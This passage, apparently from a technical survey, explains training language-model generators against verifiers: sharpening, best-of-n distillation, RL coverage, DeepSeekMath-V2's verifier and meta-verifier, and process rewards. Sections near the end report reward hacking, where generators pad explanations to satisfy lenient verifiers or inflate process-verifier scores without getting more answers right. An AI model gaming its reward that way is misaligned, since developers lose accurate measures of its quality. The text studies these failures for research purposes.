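In this example, the earlier generator, which is right 30% of the time, is trained on the judgments of a verifier that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. We assume that the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same answer, and that training changes only how often the generator writes accepted answers. In the table, partial training multiplies the ratio of accepted to rejected answers by five, and full training eliminates rejected answers.

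| Generator | Share of candidates accepted | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after filtering | Verifier gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48% | 30% | 56% | 26 points |
| Partly trained | 82% | 47% | 56% | 9 points |
| Fully trained | 100% | 56% | 56% | 0 points |

Training can raise the generator's accuracy only as high as the verifier's precision. The verifier accepts all the remaining errors, so running it again changes nothing. A second verifier with the same error rates but independent mistakes would raise accuracy from 56% to 79%. In real training, what the generator learns on one problem also affects its answers to others, so the final accuracy can be higher or lower than these figures. Training away the errors that a verifier can catch may also help explain why models gain less from checking themselves after reasoning training.

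A verifier that gives graded scores remains more useful after training than one that only passes or fails answers. If a generator has learned to match the best of 10 of its original answers, then the best of 10 new answers is as good as the best of 100 from the original generator. When quality is normally distributed and the score measures it perfectly, the first round of best-of-10 raises average quality by 1.54 standard deviations of the original distribution, the second by 0.97 and the third by 0.73. Three rounds of distilling best-of-10 apply as much selection pressure as a single best-of-1,000, so a small n in each round does not prevent overoptimization.

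### Sharpening a generator with its own scores

A generator can also train on its own judgments. This cannot add information that the model lacks, but it can make the model more likely to produce good answers. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) define sharpening as training a model to put most of its probability on the answers it scores highest. Their theory uses the simplest such score, the log-probability that the model assigns to the whole answer.

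A model's most probable answer can be hard to find, even though the model defines the probabilities. Suppose a model begins with step A 60% of the time and step B 40% of the time. A has three equally likely endings and B has only one. The answer that starts with B has a probability of 40%, and each answer that starts with A has a probability of 20%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, picks A and misses the most probable answer. Sampling several answers and comparing their probabilities would usually find it. Once training has raised the best answer's probability above 50%, greedy decoding finds it too.

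Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed for training depends on how often the original model already writes its top answer. Let C be the average, over questions, of 1 divided by that answer's probability. In the worst case, any method that learns only from the original model's samples and their probabilities needs a number of samples at least proportional to C. Distilling best-of-n comes close to this minimum. C can be enormous for long answers, though the requirement is much weaker if a nearly top answer is good enough. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid the dependence on C for some classes of model.

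In one set of experiments, small models from 2024 wrote 50 answers per question and trained on the most probable one. Compared with greedy decoding before training, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% in relative terms on MATH, 12% on a set of logic questions and 2% on GSM8K. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best checkpoint in each run.

Sharpening helps only if the model's most probable answers tend to be right. The generator in the earlier example was right 30% of the time but made one particular mistake 50% of the time, and checking its own answers lowered its accuracy to 26%. Training it on the log-probability of its final answer with β = 1 builds the same drop in accuracy into its weights, because the formula above squares each answer's probability before rescaling.

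### Copying successes or learning from rewards

Fine-tuning on accepted solutions uses a verifier to choose the examples but trains the generator to copy them all equally. Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) therefore count it as imitation in *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, and compare imitation with methods that learn from a reward for each solution, including failed ones.

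The reward depends on speed as well as correctness. A solution earns one point for every token left in its budget when it reaches the right answer. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, a solution that gets there after 300 earns about 700 points, and one that needs 900 earns about 100. A generator trained to imitate both solutions will learn to write both, while one trained on the rewards can favor the shorter.

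The proof that rewards work better needs two conditions on the original generator:

- Its correct solutions to the same problem vary widely in how many tokens they need.
- Its rewards are spread out, so that it has a reasonable chance of writing a solution that scores clearly above its own average for that problem.

With n training examples and a budget of H tokens, the worst-case shortfall of any imitation method is then at least on the order of H/√n, compared with at most H/n for a simple method that learns from rewards. Both shortfalls are measured in tokens, relative to the best generator that stays close to the original. If n grows in proportion to H, the first grows like √H and the second stays constant, so the guaranteed gap grows in tokens but shrinks as a share of the budget. Ignoring constants, a budget of 10,000 tokens with 10,000 examples gives shortfalls of 100 tokens, which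 is 1% of the budget, and 1 token.

The experiments support both the conclusion and its conditions. Setlur and colleagues trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters to imitate searches that made several wrong attempts before a right one. They compared these with best-of-n, using a verifier trained on labelled solutions. On MATH, best-of-n matched the imitation-trained models with about an eighth of the tokens. At one budget, best-of-n was 4.7 points ahead on the problems with the most varied solutions but 2.1 points behind on those with the least varied. Reinforcement learning would have taken too much compute to include in the mathematics tests, so the direct evidence for it comes from a small artificial task. Imitation also did better on that task when correct solutions varied little, mainly because the learned verifier was less accurate.

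### Does reinforcement learning widen coverage?

Training can improve a generator's single answers without necessarily increasing the number of problems it can solve. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, such as answer keys and unit tests. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given tens or hundreds of attempts at each. On Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning questions, the share of problems a 32-billion-parameter model solved within 128 attempts was about 9 percentage points higher before training.

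A two-problem example shows how both results can hold:

| | Solve rate, problem X | Solve rate, problem Y | Average accuracy, 1 draw | Average coverage, 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 93% |
| After training | 95% | 0.1% | 48% | 55% |

An ideal update with an exact verifier would never make right answers rarer. But one network has to handle every problem, so an update that favors the methods that solve one problem can make the methods needed for another less likely. If none of the answers sampled for that other problem are right, GRPO provides no signal to correct this.

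Lucky guesses could also inflate the original models' coverage, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses are therefore unlikely to explain the result. The original models also already assigned a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests that training concentrated existing abilities.

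Others disagree that this is a general limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that it does not hold for training on a curriculum, a planned sequence of problems. An easier problem can give the generator its first rewards for a method it later needs on a harder one. Setlur and colleagues argue that, as the token budget grows, a generator can keep up with the best available one only by solving new problems. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might do better. They also found that distillation from a stronger model can widen coverage, because the teacher supplies solutions the student would not have found.

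Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. A model that solves a problem once in a million attempts can already solve it in principle, but training that raises the rate to one in two makes the problem solvable in a realistic number of attempts. The trained generator is the better choice for a system that answers once, while a system that can generate hundreds of candidates and check them with an accurate verifier may do better with the original model.

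### Training both roles in DeepSeekMath-V2

If training against a fixed verifier eventually stops improving the generator, one remedy is to keep improving the verifier. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) did this for proofs in ordinary language, which have no final answer to compare with a key.

They began with 17,503 competition problems. An existing DeepSeek model wrote proofs, and mathematicians scored a sample of them: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The verifier learned to describe a proof's flaws and predict its score. For a predicted score s′ and an expert score s, its reward was

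1 − |s′ − s|

The reward was zero if the output didn't follow the required format.

A verifier can still earn this reward if it gives a bad proof the right score but invents the flaws. The researchers therefore had experts rate the verifier's critiques, then trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the average quality of its critiques from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate. The meta-verifier also produced those quality figures, so they are not independent evidence.

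The generator then trained to write a proof followed by an assessment of its own work. Before this training, it tended to declare its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. Its new reward was

0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-score) × (quality of self-critique)

where the verifier supplies the proof score, and the accuracy of the self-score is 1 minus its distance from that score. The table gives the largest possible reward in each case, with a self-critique of perfect quality.

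| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for itself | Largest reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Admitting a flaw always pays better than hiding it, but fixing the flaw pays better still.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot. The researchers kept the verifier useful by using more computation to label difficult new proofs:

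1. The verifier writes many independent critiques of each proof.
2. For every critique that reports a flaw, the meta-verifier judges several times whether the flaw is real, and the majority decides.
3. If enough critiques with the lowest score pass this test, the proof gets that score. If no reported flaw survives, it gets a 1. Otherwise, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

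If one critique finds a subtle flaw 20% of the time, at least one of 16 independent critiques will find it 97% of the time. Training on the resulting labels teaches the verifier to find more such flaws in a single pass. Labelling by repeated critique replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and the labels agreed well with expert judgment in spot checks. A flaw that every critique misses goes uncorrected, because the proof enters the training data labelled as correct.

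The final model served as both generator and verifier. For each contest problem, it wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, then used the critiques to revise the best proofs. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Expert graders judged that it solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

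Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that generators and evaluators can adapt to each other while performance by independent standards stagnates, which is why expert grading matters here. Some of Shao and colleagues' other results, including a comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are weaker evidence because the grader was their own verifier, which the generator had trained to satisfy. The experiments also don't include a generator trained against a frozen verifier, so they can't show how much of the success came from updating the verifier and how much from the large search.

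### How generators exploit a fixed verifier

Most training runs keep the verifier fixed, and Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curves showed that true quality can then fall while the verifier's score keeps rising. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied which verifier errors cause this, using a task where a program can calculate the true reward. The generator had to name which of ten features explained why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. The true reward was high if it named the relevant features and no others.

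A 4-billion-parameter model was trained for 150 steps against the exact verifier and several flawed ones. The "sufficient features" verifier checked only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. The "recall" verifier checked whether the explanation included the relevant features but did not penalize extra ones. The random errors changed which features the verifier recorded as named in the explanation. The true score was 0.731 at the start of training. Where a table cell has two figures, they come from two runs.

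| Verifier used in training | Chance of preferring the worse of two explanations | Steps with no learning signal | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficient features | 21% | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall | 13% | 75 | 0.692 |
| Allow-or-block decision only | 50% | 137 | 0.714 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 4% | 0 | 0.821 |
| Random errors on 15% | 14% | 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
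| Random errors on 30% | 31% | 0 | 0.641 |

The first two flawed verifiers were lenient, and the generator earned reward by padding its explanations. One explanation from late in training named eight features when only three mattered. The generator almost always stated the decision correctly, so the decision-only verifier gave every explanation in a group the same reward, and training nearly stopped.

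The final scores don't fully support Arunkumar and colleagues' conclusion that lenient verifiers get exploited while strict ones, which score explanations too low on average, only weaken learning. The verifiers with 15 and 30% random errors were strict in this sense, yet their runs ended with scores as low as the exploited ones. Lenient verifiers did about 2.3 times as much damage for the same amount of misranking that reached the updates. A developer watching only the reported score would also miss this damage, but would notice a problem with the noisy verifiers. In one run, the lenient sufficient-features verifier reported a final score of 0.940 when the true score was 0.667, while the noisy verifiers reported scores below the true ones.

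The study was small, using a laptop and single low-end GPUs, with no model larger than about 4 billion parameters. In ten further runs on a second implementation, the sufficient-features verifier always did worse than the exact one, but by only 0.02 to 0.10, down from 0.22 originally. The researchers could not explain why the gap was smaller.

Ranking errors mattered more than errors in score level. A verifier that used an outdated policy scored explanations much too low but ranked them nearly correctly, and the generator reached 0.840 and 0.875. A developer can therefore benefit from measuring, before training, how often a verifier prefers the worse of two answers.

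### Rewarding the reasoning as well as the answer

Process verifiers can help with the groups that give GRPO no signal, because wrong solutions may still contain good steps. But process scores are easy to exploit if they replace the answer check. Agrawal, Liu and Huang trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with several combinations of process scores and answer checks. The table shows average accuracy over six benchmarks. "Combined" means multiplying the step scores into one reward, and "separate" means crediting each step with its own score and the scores of later steps.

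| Training reward | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer check only | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Combined step scores only | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| Separate step scores only | 21.7% | – |
| Answer check; combined step scores if all answers fail | 26.7% | – |
| Answer check; separate step scores if all answers fail | 27.8% | 43.6% |

When the step scores replaced the answer check, the smaller model learned to write solutions that earned higher scores from the process verifier, without a matching gain in correctness. The verifier used in training gave those solutions an average score of 0.51, while a different process verifier gave them 0.03. Using the step scores only for groups with no right answers removed most of the harm and gave a modest improvement over the answer check alone. Much of that improvement came from one small benchmark, where accuracy rose from 15% to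 28%.

Another way to prevent a judgment of the reasoning from overriding the answer check is to require both a right answer and sound reasoning. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that about 17% of model responses to science and engineering problems reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. Rewarding only the answer reinforces those flaws, so *PRIME* trained models with a reward of 1 only if gpt-oss-120B judged both the answer and the reasoning correct, and compared this with having the same judge check only the answer.

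| Generator | Average of seven benchmarks, answer only | Answer and reasoning | AIME 2024, answer only | Answer and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 37.1% | 41.7% | 21.0% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.2% | 47.1% | 28.9% | 37.1% |

This reward is safer than using process scores alone because a wrong answer earns no reward, however convincing its reasoning looks. If the reasoning check passed every solution, the reward would be the same as the answer-only version. The greater risk is that the check rejects sound solutions and leaves the generator with too few rewards.

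The reasoning check was useful but far from reliable. On a deliberately difficult set of right answers with flawed reasoning, gpt-oss-120B recognised the flaw only 46% of the time. Better verifiers led to better generators. Across the five model verifiers that Wang and colleagues tested in training, accuracy at judging whole solutions explained more than 92% of the variation in the generators' final scores, though five is a small sample. But on SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions, the 14-billion-parameter model scored lower with the reasoning check (31.6%) than with the answer-only reward (41.3%).
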